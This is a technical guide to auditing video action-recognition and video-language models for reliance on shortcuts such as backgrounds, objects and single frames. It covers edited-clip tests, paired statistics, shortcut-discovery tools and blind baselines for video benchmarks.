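The first drop is a rough estimate, because the ordinary scores come from all 19,877 clips and the other scores come from the 5,631 that passed the size filter. An auditor should also score the unedited versions of those 5,631 clips. The second drop comes from a fairer comparison, since the same people appear on both kinds of background.

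Even so, comparing against this control may overstate how much the model relies on the scene. A skier will usually fit better on another slope than in a kitchen, because the camera distance, ground and light are more alike, so editing faults are probably more visible in the kitchen. The new slope may also bring back objects that the mask removed, such as ski poles. A useful extra control is to paste the person back onto their own inpainted background, which measures how much the editing affects the model's performance when the scene is unchanged.

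Two results from Li and colleagues suggest that scores on edited clips drop partly because the images look unnatural. They placed people on backgrounds unrelated to the action, and TSM scored 40.4% with photographs of places, 37.4% with computer-generated paintings and 34.3% with wavy stripes. They also tested TSM on ARAS, a set of real clips that show familiar actions in unusual places. It scored 57.9%, 13 points below its score on ordinary clips, whereas the average drop on the edited clips was 34 points. This comparison is loose, because the two sets contain different clips and a rare setting may still offer some helpful context. Even so, an auditor shouldn't report the drop on edited clips as a forecast of the drop in real use.

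### Freezing the frame

Li and colleagues placed people from existing video clips on unrelated backgrounds and called the results SCUBA. They made 7,680 clips from HMDB51, 13,650 from UCF101 and 30,570 from Kinetics-400, each set divided equally among photograph, painting and stripe backgrounds. An unrelated background removes the helpful scenery without deliberately suggesting another answer, so the score reflects how well the model does with the person alone.

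Three online workers judged whether the action in each clip was still recognisable, and the majority view was used. They confirmed the labelled action in 85% of the Kinetics clips, 86% of the HMDB51 clips and 96% of the UCF101 clips. The workers only had to say whether the moving parts showed a named action, which is much easier than picking the action from 400 labels. These figures therefore show that most clips kept enough evidence of the action after editing, but they aren't a human baseline for the models' scores.

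A good result on SCUBA doesn't prove that a model uses movement, because the person's clothing and equipment are still in the clip. Li and colleagues therefore made SCUFO, a set of frozen clips that each repeat one frame of a SCUBA clip for its full length. A model that still names the action must be using something visible in a single frame.

They then counted the clips that a model got right when the person moved and wrong when the person was frozen. The last column of the table shows this count.

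| Model | Ordinary clips | Unrelated background | Frozen | Right moving, wrong frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSM | 71.1% | 37.4% | 17.2% | 22.8% |
| Swin-T | 74.0% | 41.7% | 18.2% | 25.9% |
| UniformerV2 | 87.8% | 68.5% | 44.0% | 27.0% |

UniformerV2 beats Swin-T by 27 points on unrelated backgrounds but by only 1 point in the last column, which suggests that the larger lead overstates how much better it recognises actions. Of the moving clips UniformerV2 classified correctly, it also classified about 61% correctly when they were frozen, compared with 38% for Swin-T. Li and colleagues attribute UniformerV2's strong static bias to its starting weights, which came from CLIP, a model of single images.

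The frozen score reflects both shortcuts and legitimate evidence of the action. A person upside down on their hands is good evidence of a handstand, because posture is part of the action in a way that a swimsuit is not. A fall detector might reasonably flag a frozen picture of someone lying on the floor if its stated job is to find people who are lying down, but the same result is a warning sign if its job is to tell a fall from a nap.

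Another of their tests sets movement against appearance. They placed a moving person on a striped background and added a still cut-out of someone from a clip of another action. When limited to those two actions, Swin-T predicted the moving person's action in 73% of the Kinetics clips. Chance is 50%, so movement had some influence, but the model predicted the still figure's action in more than a quarter of the clips.

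Li and colleagues built these tests to evaluate StillMix, a training method meant to reduce static bias. They compared eight versions of Swin-T, each trained differently, and found that their ranking changed from test to test. The rank correlation between any two tests was below 0.75, where 1 means the same order. An auditor therefore can't skip the other tests because a model passes one.

### Altering an object

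To test whether a model relies on an object, the auditor can hide that object and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. Fukuzawa and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Painting a flat colour inside the object's outline removes its texture but keeps its shape. Covering the object's bounding box also removes its shape and a little of the background. In both cases, they left any part of a person inside the masked area visible.

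To choose between erasing an object and replacing it with a flat silhouette, an auditor needs to know what the label depends on. Something-Something v2 has separate labels for putting an object onto something and for pretending to put it there, and only the object's position distinguishes them. Erasing the object removes that information. A flat silhouette keeps the position but makes the object harder to recognise, so a model is less able to predict "tearing" from the presence of paper alone.

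Fukuzawa and colleagues used these masks mainly in training, but they also tested models on masked clips. A CLIP-based model classified 12.9% of ordinary Something-Something v2 clips correctly. Its accuracy fell to 9.4% when the people were covered and the objects left visible, and to 5.2% when the people were left visible and the objects and background were reduced to flat colours. This is consistent with the model relying on objects, but the evidence is weak because the model had only 16 training clips per label and did poorly even on the ordinary clips.

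If the suspected cue is a single object, the auditor can remove it from some clips and add it to others. Suppose a fall detector is suspected of reacting to the crash mat in its training laboratory. The auditor would remove the mat from clips of falls and add it to clips of people walking. If the detector then misses the falls and raises alarms for the walkers, it is relying on the mat. The walking clips also help rule out editing faults as the explanation, because any confusion they caused would have to make the detector report a fall specifically.

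### Mimed actions

Videos of mimes show actions with misleading or missing context, without any editing. *Mimetics* contains 713 such clips, found by searching YouTube in several languages for people miming, imitating or using invisible objects. It includes only clips in which a human observer could recognise the action. The clips cover 50 of the Kinetics labels, with about 14 clips for each.

A network that correctly classified 74.5% of ordinary Kinetics clips got only 8.6% right when the actions were mimed. It labeled a clip of someone miming playing the piano on a cloth-covered table "massaging back", presumably because the table looked like a massage table. A network that used features of body posture scored 14.2% on the mimed clips, which is also low, but it had scored only 32.8% on ordinary clips. Its accuracy therefore fell by a little over half, compared with almost nine tenths for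 the first network.

These low scores have other causes besides missing context. Professional mimes exaggerate, and the first network got 4.9% of their clips right, compared with 9.8% for other people. The gap was larger for the posture network, which got 5.4% right for professional mimes and 17.8% for other people. The long list of labels also lowers scores, because Kinetics has different labels for eating different foods and a mime's food is invisible. Training the posture network on just the 50 relevant labels raised its score from 14.2% to 25.1%.

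A relevant object or setting is still visible in 129 of the clips. Excluding these clips lowers the first network's accuracy from 8.4% to 4.5%, so it classified about a quarter of the 129 correctly.

Chung and colleagues found that models which did well on the mimed clips also tended to name the person's action in HAT's pasted clips. This supports using pasted clips, because mimed footage has none of their editing faults. But a generally better model will tend to do better on both, which weakens this evidence.

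An auditor can apply the same idea by filming new videos. For a fall detector, actors could fall in a bedroom, an office and a corridor, then lie down slowly in the same places. Filming takes more work than pasting, and the pairs will never match exactly because no actor falls the same way twice, but every frame is real.

### How different kinds of model compare

In December 2025, Zhou and colleagues used HAT's clips to compare recognition models with image-text models and InternVL3, a family of video-language models. To make the results comparable, they had the models choose from five answers for each clip: the person's action, the action associated with the background, and three actions chosen at random.

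| Model | Person's action | Background's action | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 35.8% | 55.4% | 8.8% |
| CLIP | 29.3% | 53.7% | 17.1% |
| SigLIP2 | 25.5% | 58.9% | 15.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 40.3% | 48.8% | 10.9% |
| InternVL3-78B | 45.7% | 48.4% | 5.9% |
| Guessing | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Every model chose the background's action more often than the person's. The video-language models did best. Increasing InternVL3 from 8 billion to 78 billion parameters raised the rate at which it chose the person's action by 5.4 points, but lowered the rate for the background's action by only 0.4 points. Nearly all of the gain came from clips in which the smaller model chose neither. Using more frames both raised the rate for the person's action and lowered the rate for the background's.

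Some of the video-language models' advantage may come from extra frames rather than their design, because they could take several frames while CLIP and SigLIP2 received one. An auditor comparing two systems should give them the same number of frames where possible, and otherwise report the difference.

The five-answer format also raises the scores. Slow-Only named the background's action in about 26% of clips when it had all 400 labels available, less than half its score with five. With five answers, a model that gets no information from the person can still rule out the three random ones and choose the one that fits the scene. On the mimed clips, Slow-Only went from 6.3% with 400 labels to 57.6% with five. Scores from different formats therefore aren't directly comparable, and an audit should report the format closest to the intended use.

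Averages hide large differences between labels. When CLIP could choose from all 400 labels, it named the background's action in 89% of clips with a "presenting weather forecast" background and in none with a "playing clarinet" background. The five worst backgrounds included "decorating the christmas tree" and "cutting pineapple", where the tree and the fruit probably matter more than the room. For an audit, the label in the written claim is the one that matters, because a low average would not be reassuring if the bias were concentrated on falls.

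This workshop paper covers a handful of models, and Zhou and colleagues caution that results on synthetic clips may not follow real-world trends. They also found that rewording the question changed a video-language model's scores, so an auditor should settle on the wording before testing. InternVL3 is no longer recent, and newer models should be tested separately.

### Simulated and generated video

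A simulator can change one feature and keep everything else the same. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert, 2026) varies skin colour using BEDLAM, a system that animates realistic human bodies with recorded movements. Its 8,400 clips combine 7 skin textures, 20 actions, 10 versions of each action, 2 camera positions and 3 backgrounds. In one example, a model correctly labelled a light-skinned figure's cartwheel but labelled the same cartwheel "capoeira", an Afro-Brazilian martial art, when the figure had darker skin. Since the movement, clothes, light and camera were identical, only the skin texture can explain the change.

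Simulated people, however, don't look quite like filmed ones. Băltărețu and colleagues tried five models and dropped two, X3D and Slow, from the bias analysis because they performed close to random guessing on the simulated clips. If a model fails on the unaltered clip, changing a cue reveals little. The team also chose the camera position and background that worked best for each action, so the results apply to favourable conditions. An auditor using a simulator should first run the model on unaltered simulated clips and stop there if it can't recognise the actions.

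Generative video models might offer as much control as a simulator, with more natural images. Băltărețu and colleagues considered them but decided against it, because the test needs several videos that differ in only one attribute, and generative models can introduce faults. They acknowledge that such models are improving fast. *S3Aug* (2023) generates new videos from the segmented regions of existing ones, but uses them as extra training data, where an unintended change does less harm than in a paired test.

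A generator replacing a kitchen with a garden may also alter the person's hands, speed or clothing. An auditor could check for this by having the generator redraw the clip with its original background. If the recognition model's answers change on those clips, the generator is altering more than the background. People should also compare the movement in both versions, since a changed action can be harder to notice in a smooth, realistic clip than in a roughly pasted one.

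### Telling a real drop from chance

Suppose an auditor runs a model on 400 pairs of clips, with one original and one altered version in each pair:

| | Right on altered | Wrong on altered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on original | 252 | 48 | 300 |
| Wrong on original | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 272 | 128 | 400 |

Accuracy falls from 75% to 68%. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether chance could explain the fall. It ignores the 332 pairs in which the model was right both times or wrong both times, and looks at the 68 in which the result changed. If the alteration made no difference overall, about 34 should have changed in each direction. Write b for the 48 pairs that the model got right only on the original, and c for the 20 it got right only on the altered version:

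(b − c)² / (b + c) = 28² / 68 ≈ 11.5

If there were no real difference, a value above 3.84 would occur in about 5% of tests, and a value of 11.5 or higher in fewer than one in a thousand.

The auditor also needs to know how large the drop might be. With n pairs, the approximate 95% interval is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

which gives 7 points plus or minus 4, or about 3 to 11. If the auditor had ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of clips, the interval would have been about 1 to 13.

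The same 7-point fall is much less certain if many pairs change in both directions. If 124 pairs had changed one way and 96 the other, the statistic would be 3.6, below the usual threshold. If 60 had changed each way, accuracy would be the same on both versions even though the alteration affected 120 results. The auditor should therefore report b and c as well as the difference in accuracy.

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but altered clips often aren't. Li and colleagues made 2,560 clips with photographic backgrounds from only 256 HMDB51 originals, and versions of the same original are not independent evidence. The simplest remedy is to use one altered version of each original. Recurring scenes cause the same problem. In that case, the auditor can calculate the drop for each room and see how much it varies.

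McNemar's test can't separate a background effect from an editing fault, so each altered clip is better paired with an edited control clip than with the untouched original. In a background swap, the control puts the same person on a background from another clip of the same action, while the altered clip uses a background from a different action. The auditor should then count the clips that the model classifies correctly in the control version but labels with the background's action in the altered version, since those are the evidence for background bias.

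## Searching for shortcuts nobody has named

If a fall detector relies on the date stamp in the corner of the laboratory's footage, an auditor who only swaps backgrounds and removes crash mats will miss that shortcut. Several kinds of tool search for cues that nobody has thought to alter. Researchers developed most of them on still images, and they differ in how much access to the model they need.

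### Attribution maps and their clusters

An attribution map marks how much each pixel contributed to a model's answer. Layer-wise relevance propagation, one way to make such a map, starts from the score the network gave its answer and passes that score back through the network. At each layer it divides a unit's relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

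Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer, and k runs over all the units that feed j. If unit j has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. Each unit passes on all of its relevance, so the pixels' relevances add up to the original score.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers that both recognised horses well in PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. Maps of the pixels that influenced each classifier's answer highlighted the horse and rider for one, a neural network, but the bottom left corner for the other, an older design called a Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in that corner. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the second classifier's "horse" answer, and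 pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

Somebody still had to look at the right maps. The same team's Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) reduces that work:

1. Compute a map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to one small size.
3. Measure how similar the maps are to one another and group them with spectral clustering, which finds groups in a network of similarities.
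4. Check the eigenvalues that the clustering produces. A large jump between two successive values indicates well-separated groups, which a person then inspects.

For horses, this produced four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide ones. It also exposed a shortcut in the neural network. Aeroplane photographs usually have plain blue edges, and padding the pictures to make them square had turned those edges into a cue. People had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye and missed this shortcut. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

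The two separate groups for one tag suggest that SpRAy handles cues that change position poorly. It compares where the relevance falls, so it suits a cue that stays in one place, such as a date stamp or a wall filmed by a fixed camera. If the same wall were filmed with a hand-held camera, it would appear all over the frame, and its relevance maps might never form a group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that relevance computed in a deeper layer, where units tend to respond to whole concepts, can separate cues that overlap in the picture. Even so, in their retest on images, SpRAy struggled with complex features and with severe imbalance between groups. Imbalance is likely in an audit, because the clips that break a strong correlation are rare.

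An auditor needs the model's weights to compute these maps, but no labels for the cues.

### What the internal units respond to

Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, designed a method for video from the start. It measures whether the units inside a network respond to static or dynamic information, where "dynamic" means anything that takes more than one frame to see:

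1. Make static pairs, in which both clips have the same frames but in shuffled order.
2. Make dynamic pairs, in which the same clip appears in two artistic styles, so that colours and textures differ while the movement stays the same.
3. Run the network on all the pairs and record each unit's output.
4. For each unit, calculate the correlation between its outputs for the two members of a pair, across all pairs of that kind.

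A unit counts as static if its correlation is above 0.5 only on static pairs, and as dynamic if it is above 0.5 only on dynamic pairs. Units above 0.5 on both are called "joint", and those above it on neither are called "residual". Nearly all the single-stream networks trained on Kinetics-400 had mainly static and joint units in their last layer. The exception was FastOnly, which takes more frames, spaced closer together.

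For whole layers, Kowal and colleagues report percentages, which are hard to read because their formula gives a share to a third kind of pair, two identical copies. Converting the percentages back gives these approximate average correlations for the last layer:

| Trained on | SlowOnly, static pairs | SlowOnly, dynamic pairs | FastOnly, static pairs | FastOnly, dynamic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
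| Kinetics-400 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Diving48 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Something-Something v2 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.61 |

The Diving48 row is surprising because RESOUND designed that dataset to make static cues nearly useless. To check the result, Kowal and colleagues trained networks on shuffled frames. These networks kept much more of their usual accuracy on Diving48 and Kinetics-400 than on Something-Something v2. Shuffled frames of a dive still show the tuck, the twist and the entry, so a network may be able to identify the dive from a few postures. Such a network would be static in this sense without relying on the pool or the board, and posture is legitimate evidence of a dive.

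The method needs the network's internal activations but no labels. It doesn't identify specific cues, and a unit that encodes static information may have little effect on the answer. The artistic styles also leave outlines mostly intact, so a unit that responds to the shape of a crash mat could score high on both kinds of pair and be counted as "joint". The result is probably most useful for deciding where to search next. For example, a network with hardly any dynamic units is worth searching at length for static cues.

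### Grouping the errors

A model that relies on a cue should make similar mistakes wherever the cue appears without its usual label. Tools such as Domino and Distilling Failures look for groups of misclassified images that share a feature. They treat each input as one item, which works badly when the cue appears in only some frames of a video.

Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2025), in *TRoVe*, adapted the idea to sequences of images. Their method works in four steps:

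1. Split every labelled validation clip into frames. Repeat each frame to make a frozen clip, and pass that through the model's own visual encoder.
2. Cluster the resulting features, so that each cluster holds frames that look alike, such as frames with trees.
3. For each cluster C and label y, compute the error contribution. This is the accuracy on clips labelled y with no frame in C, minus the accuracy on clips labelled y with at least one frame in C.
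4. Take the frames in C that come from misclassified clips labelled y, and run the model on the frozen version of each. The static bias score is its average confidence in the same wrong answer it gave for the full clip.

The sum of the two scores determines each candidate's rank. Suppose a fall detector is right on 95% of "no fall" clips without a crash mat and on 60% of those with one. The error contribution is the difference, 0.35. If the detector's average confidence in "fall" is 0.8 on frozen frames from the misclassified mat clips, the static bias score is 0.8 and the total is 1.15. An auditor should read both scores as well as the total, because a cluster with an error contribution of zero and a static bias score of 0.9 would outrank one with scores of 0.35 and 0.5.

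To test the method, Varma and colleagues trained 101 small models on sequences of a blue circle moving north, south, east or west. In training, a red background, a red rectangle or a red circle appeared mostly with the label "moving south". The method then ranked frames for the label on which the cue caused errors. Between 98% and 100% of its top 25 frames contained the planted cue, compared with 58% to 68% for Distilling Failures and 15% to 20% for a random order. The videos were very simple, and because every model had a planted bias, the test didn't measure how often the method would report a shortcut in a model that has none.

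On Kinetics-400, it reported between 36 and 116 static cues for each of six video models. One cluster for VideoCLIP-XL, which matches videos to written labels, consisted of babies and was linked to errors on "sticking tongue out". A check with an object detector confirmed that accuracy on that label was 15.4 points lower when a baby was present. The wrong answers included "baby waking up" and "carrying baby", which fits the explanation that the model uses babies as a cue. But the videos were not edited to add or remove babies, so accuracy may have been lower because a baby's tongue is harder to see.

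The method requires labelled clips, the model's encoder and its confidence scores, so an auditor who receives only final answers can't use it. It also can't detect a perfect correlation, since a mat causes no errors if nobody in the validation set walks across one.

### Asking a language model for suspects

SpurLens needs only the model's answers. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, built it to test whether models that take images and text recognise objects by their surroundings:

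1. GPT-4 lists up to 32 things that often appear in pictures of the target object, then filters out unsuitable ones, such as parts of the object itself.
2. An object detector, OWLv2, scores every image for each suggested cue.
3. For each cue, the tool selects the K images with the highest scores and the K with the lowest.
4. The audited model answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether the target is present.
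5. The tool subtracts the rate of "yes" answers without the cue from the rate with it, and reports the cue with the largest gap.

The gap between a model's results with and without the cue measures how much recognition depends on the cue if all the images contain the target, and how often the cue makes the model report something that isn't there if none do. Llama-3.2 recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. It also reported a non-existent hydrant seven times as often in street scenes as in random images. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, GPT-4o-mini's average recognition rate fell from 88.0% with the strongest cue for each object to 67.6% without it.

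Picking the largest of many measured gaps overstates its true size. With 30 irrelevant cues, 50 images with each cue and 50 without, and a true recognition rate of 85%, the largest gap would average about 15 points by chance alone if the gaps were independent. Hosseini and colleagues found that their gaps exceeded a random baseline. An auditor should still remeasure the gap for the selected cue on images that weren't used to select it.

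They also had people check the detector's output, and the people agreed with it in 93% of sampled cases on COCO and 90% on ImageNet. The tool is designed to find some strong cues reliably, but it isn't guaranteed to find them all. For falls, GPT-4 might well propose stairs and wet floors, but like the untrained object test, it would miss a cue specific to the developer's footage, such as a laboratory curtain. The filter also drops cues that a detector can't outline, such as sunlight.

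### Planting a shortcut to test the tools

In the horse example, the maps highlighted a tag that a person could recognise as irrelevant. That one success is little evidence of how often such tools fail, so Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts on purpose in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class, then trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

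The tests covered attribution maps and two other kinds of explanation, concept activation and training-point ranking. TCAV, the version of concept activation tested, measures how sensitive a model's answer is to a concept that the user defines with examples. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced an answer.

They measured the maps' visual similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. On hand X-rays with the tag, the flawed model's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that marks only the tag. So the maps do highlight a visible cue when the auditor supplies images that contain it. But the sound model's maps scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the same comparison, although that model didn't use the tag. A map that highlights the tag is therefore poor evidence that the model relies on it.

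An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may have only untagged images to examine. On such images, three of the four map methods gave similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 between the maps for the flawed and the sound model, and the fourth gave 0.75. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps gave no usable warning. By their rule of thumb, the three lower figures indicate weak similarity, so the maps did differ, but a real auditor has no sound version of the model to compare against. The map methods failed on the blurred background even when the auditor knew about it.

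They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some were told about possible spurious cues and others weren't. The table gives median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

| Explanation | Not told, sound model | Not told, flawed model | Told, sound model | Told, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
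| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who knew about the cues and used TCAV rejected the flawed model. The explanations gave the others some help, since people using maps or TCAV rated the flawed model a point below the sound one. But a rating of 3 means they were undecided, which isn't enough for an audit.

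*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concluded more hopefully that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposed a way to compare how well all types of explanation do this. More recent tests have also gone better. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a coloured block in 0% to 100% of training images, in steps of ten percentage points. Its explanation scores rose as the models relied more on the block, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. This shows that the scores respond to a shortcut, but that is an easier test than having someone who doesn't know about the block identify it.

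A test on audio comes closer to the auditor's problem. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five correlations, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. The search described three of the four clearly, but for the last it reported a continuous sound when the actual cue was wind. It raised no false alarms on models that had learned no shortcut. The result is encouraging for video, which also unfolds over time, but five planted cues are too few to estimate an error rate.

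Other recent work tries to find shortcuts without a human inspector. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) extracts concepts from inside a frozen image model and simulates small corrections to its errors. A concept is suspect if correcting missed cases tends to strengthen it and correcting false alarms tends to weaken it. Suppressing the suspect concepts substantially improved accuracy for the worst-affected group on two standard image benchmarks. This is better evidence than a plausible heat map because it tests how the concepts affect the model's answers.

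### SpuriVerse: from errors to confirmed cues

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, combined several of these ideas and added an intervention at the end. They started from the errors of one strong model on image questions with multiple-choice answers:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 questions from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o reviewed these errors and proposed misleading cues. This left 1,717 questions.
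3. Two members of the team checked the proposals, corrected some, and kept 194.
4. For each remaining question, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same right answer, one with the cue and one without. An image generator made ten pictures of each, and people checked them.
5. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max answered the question for every picture. The team kept the cue if at least one model scored 30 or more points lower with it. This left 124.

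In one example, a model answers that the weather is rainy because a person is holding an umbrella, although the sun is visibly shining. In another, a model answers that someone walking with ski poles is skiing. Each of the 124 cues comes with the original question and ten generated pictures that contain the cue, for a total of 1,364 questions.

The people in step 3 kept only 11% of the cues that reached them from GPT-4o. Of the 194 cues they found convincing, 70 then failed the test with generated pictures. By that test, an auditor who had stopped at a convincing explanation would have been wrong about more than a third of them.

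The test is loose because, with only ten pictures per version, a difference of three is enough for a cue to pass. A model that got half the pictures right regardless of the cue would show a drop that large about 13% of the time, and at least one of three such independent models would do so about 34% of the time. Some of the 124 cues may therefore have passed by luck, and an auditor should use far more than ten pictures per version.

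Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, none of them recent any longer. These are four of the results:

| Model | Original questions | Generated, with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model beat guessing on the original questions. The paper's abstract gives the best score as 37.1%, but its results table has two models at 37.9%. GPT-4o scored only 15.3%, as expected, because the set consists of questions it had already got wrong. The column for generated pictures gives a fairer comparison, although GPT-4o also helped select those.

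SpuriVerse's authors acknowledge that relying on GPT-4o's errors may limit the benchmark to cues close to that model's training data. The final check is meant to reduce this bias, but it can do so only partly, because a cue passes if it misleads any one of the three models, including GPT-4o. A different model could therefore score high on SpuriVerse and still have shortcuts of its own. An auditor could instead run the same pipeline on the audited model's errors, which requires only its answers and a set of labelled questions.

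### Confirming a cue, and what remains untested on video

A cue found by any of these searches is a hypothesis until an intervention confirms it. The auditor should write down the cue and the wrong answer they expect it to cause, then run a paired test on clips that the search didn't use. For the date stamp, the edited controls could carry unrelated text of the same size.

Testing more candidate cues produces more false confirmations. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 40 irrelevant cues would produce about two. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of cues tested, which gives 0.125% here.

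Much of the evidence for these tools comes from single images, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to data that unfold over time. SpurLens and SpuriVerse could in principle work on video by running a detector on every frame or generating clips. But the generator would have to change the cue while keeping the action the same, which is harder than keeping one feature, such as sunny weather, constant in a still image.

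TRoVe handles video, but Varma and colleagues tested it on models that match clips to a fixed list of labels, so its performance on video-language models that write free-form answers is unknown. It also searches frame by frame, so it would miss a cue that exists only across frames, such as a camera that always jolts just before a staged fall. Kowal and colleagues' method could classify units that respond to the jolt as dynamic, which an auditor might mistake for evidence that the model isn't using a shortcut.

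## Checking whether the test questions require the video

The question and answer options in a test of a video-language model can give away the right answer. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang et al., 2026) cites a question about where someone is pouring cooking oil, with the options into the sink, onto the floor, onto the counter and into the wok. A model can choose the wok just from knowing about kitchens, so even a thousand correct answers to questions like this would not show that it can follow a video.

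To find such questions, an auditor takes information away from the model and records how much of its score remains.

### Withholding the video step by step

The sequence starts with the answer options alone and adds one thing at a time:

| What the model receives | What a higher score than in the row above suggests |
|---|---|
| Answer options only (compare with guessing) | The wording or position of the right option gives it away |
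| Question and options | The phrasing or general knowledge narrows the choice |
| Question, options and a black screen | The model reacts to the format of the input, since the screen shows nothing |
| One frame | Static cues help |
| All sampled frames, shuffled | Seeing more moments helps |
| All sampled frames, in order | The order of events helps |

*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran most of these steps on many benchmarks. The scores below are for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Video-MME is a widely used general test, and TVBench is meant to test whether models follow the order of events.

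| Benchmark | Guessing | No video | One frame | 32 frames, shuffled | 32 frames, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 25% | 40% | 42% | 64% | 66% |
| TVBench | 33% | 37% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

On Video-MME, the model scores 15 points above guessing when given only the text, and adding one frame raises the score by 2 points. Going from one frame to 32 adds 22 points even when the frames are in random order, and restoring the order adds only 2 more. On TVBench, the model's entire gain from the video comes from having the frames in order.

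Some models may decline to answer when there is no video, which makes the questions seem to depend on the video more than they do. Song and colleagues told their blind readers (models that get only the text) to guess. They treat a score 10 or more points below chance as a possible fault in the answer format. A black screen gives the model a video input, but the model may treat the blackness as evidence. It could reasonably answer no when asked whether anyone fell, which would be correct for every clip without a fall. An auditor should therefore run the test both with no video and with a black screen, and investigate any large difference between the results.

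The order of the answer options also affects the score. When Song and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B with eight different orders, the median gap between its best and worst scores on a benchmark was 5 points, and the model changed its answer on a median of 37% of questions. A single blind run in one order is therefore a poor baseline for a full-video score that is only a few points higher.

For tests without answer options, an auditor can use the best constant answer as a blind baseline. *Evidence-Aligned Benchmarking and Learning for Medical Video Language Models* (2026) includes a task that asks when certain criteria are met in a medical video. Most of the criteria are never met, so always answering "never met" scored 66.4, higher than any trained model. Another group of questions asks for the times of events. Of these test questions, 30% have no event to find, and always answering "none"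 scored 35.9. The benchmark therefore reports separately how well a model finds the events that do occur.

### How the 115-benchmark audit works

Song and colleagues counted 605 video benchmarks released in the past five years and audited 115 of them, all multiple-choice, in English and answerable without sound. They drew up to 300 questions from each. An "attacker" in their audit is a model or a simple rule that tries to answer with part of the input missing. The exploitability of a benchmark B is the best attacker's margin over chance:

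ε(B) = max acc(a) − c

Here acc(a) is the accuracy of attacker a, the maximum runs over all the attackers tried, and c is the accuracy of guessing. The benchmark "breaks" if

ε(B) ≥ s* − c − δ

where s* is the score of a reference model with the full video and δ is a tolerance of 5 points. The reference was usually Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames.

Suppose guessing gets 25% and the reference model gets 70%. The benchmark breaks at an exploitability of 70 − 25 − 5 = 40 points, so a blind score of 65% or more breaks it. Chance cancels out of the rule, so the benchmark breaks whenever an attacker comes within 5 points of the full-video score.

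With a blind score of 64%, this benchmark would not count as broken, although 39 of the 45 points above chance would be available without the video. Under the same rule, a benchmark can also count as broken when no one has found a shortcut. If the reference model scores only 29%, for example, the threshold is 24%, which is below chance. On HourVideo, a test with hour-long videos, Claude Opus 5 scored between 23% and 26% regardless of how many frames it received, and chance is 20%. A verdict of "broken" on a test like that may only mean that the test is too hard for the reference model. An auditor should therefore report the exploitability and the reference score along with the verdict.

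There are five levels, and the attackers at each level include all those from the levels before it:

| Level | What the new attackers receive | Benchmarks that first break here |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The answer options only | 17 |
| Text | The question as well | 13 |
| Pool | Other test questions and their answers | 5 |
| Frame | One frame, or written captions of 32 frames | 27 |
| Order | 32 shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
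| Unbroken | | 38 |

So 35 of the 115 broke before any attacker had seen a frame, and 38 survived every level.

On ExAct, a benchmark of expert comments on sports and other skills, Claude Opus 5 picked the right comment for 240 of 300 questions from the answer options alone, without seeing the question or the video. Guessing would get about 60. In one question about a basketball shot, the four wrong options refer to "the player" and give a reason for their advice, while the right one refers to "the participant" and gives no reason. The wrong options were apparently written separately, in a different style.

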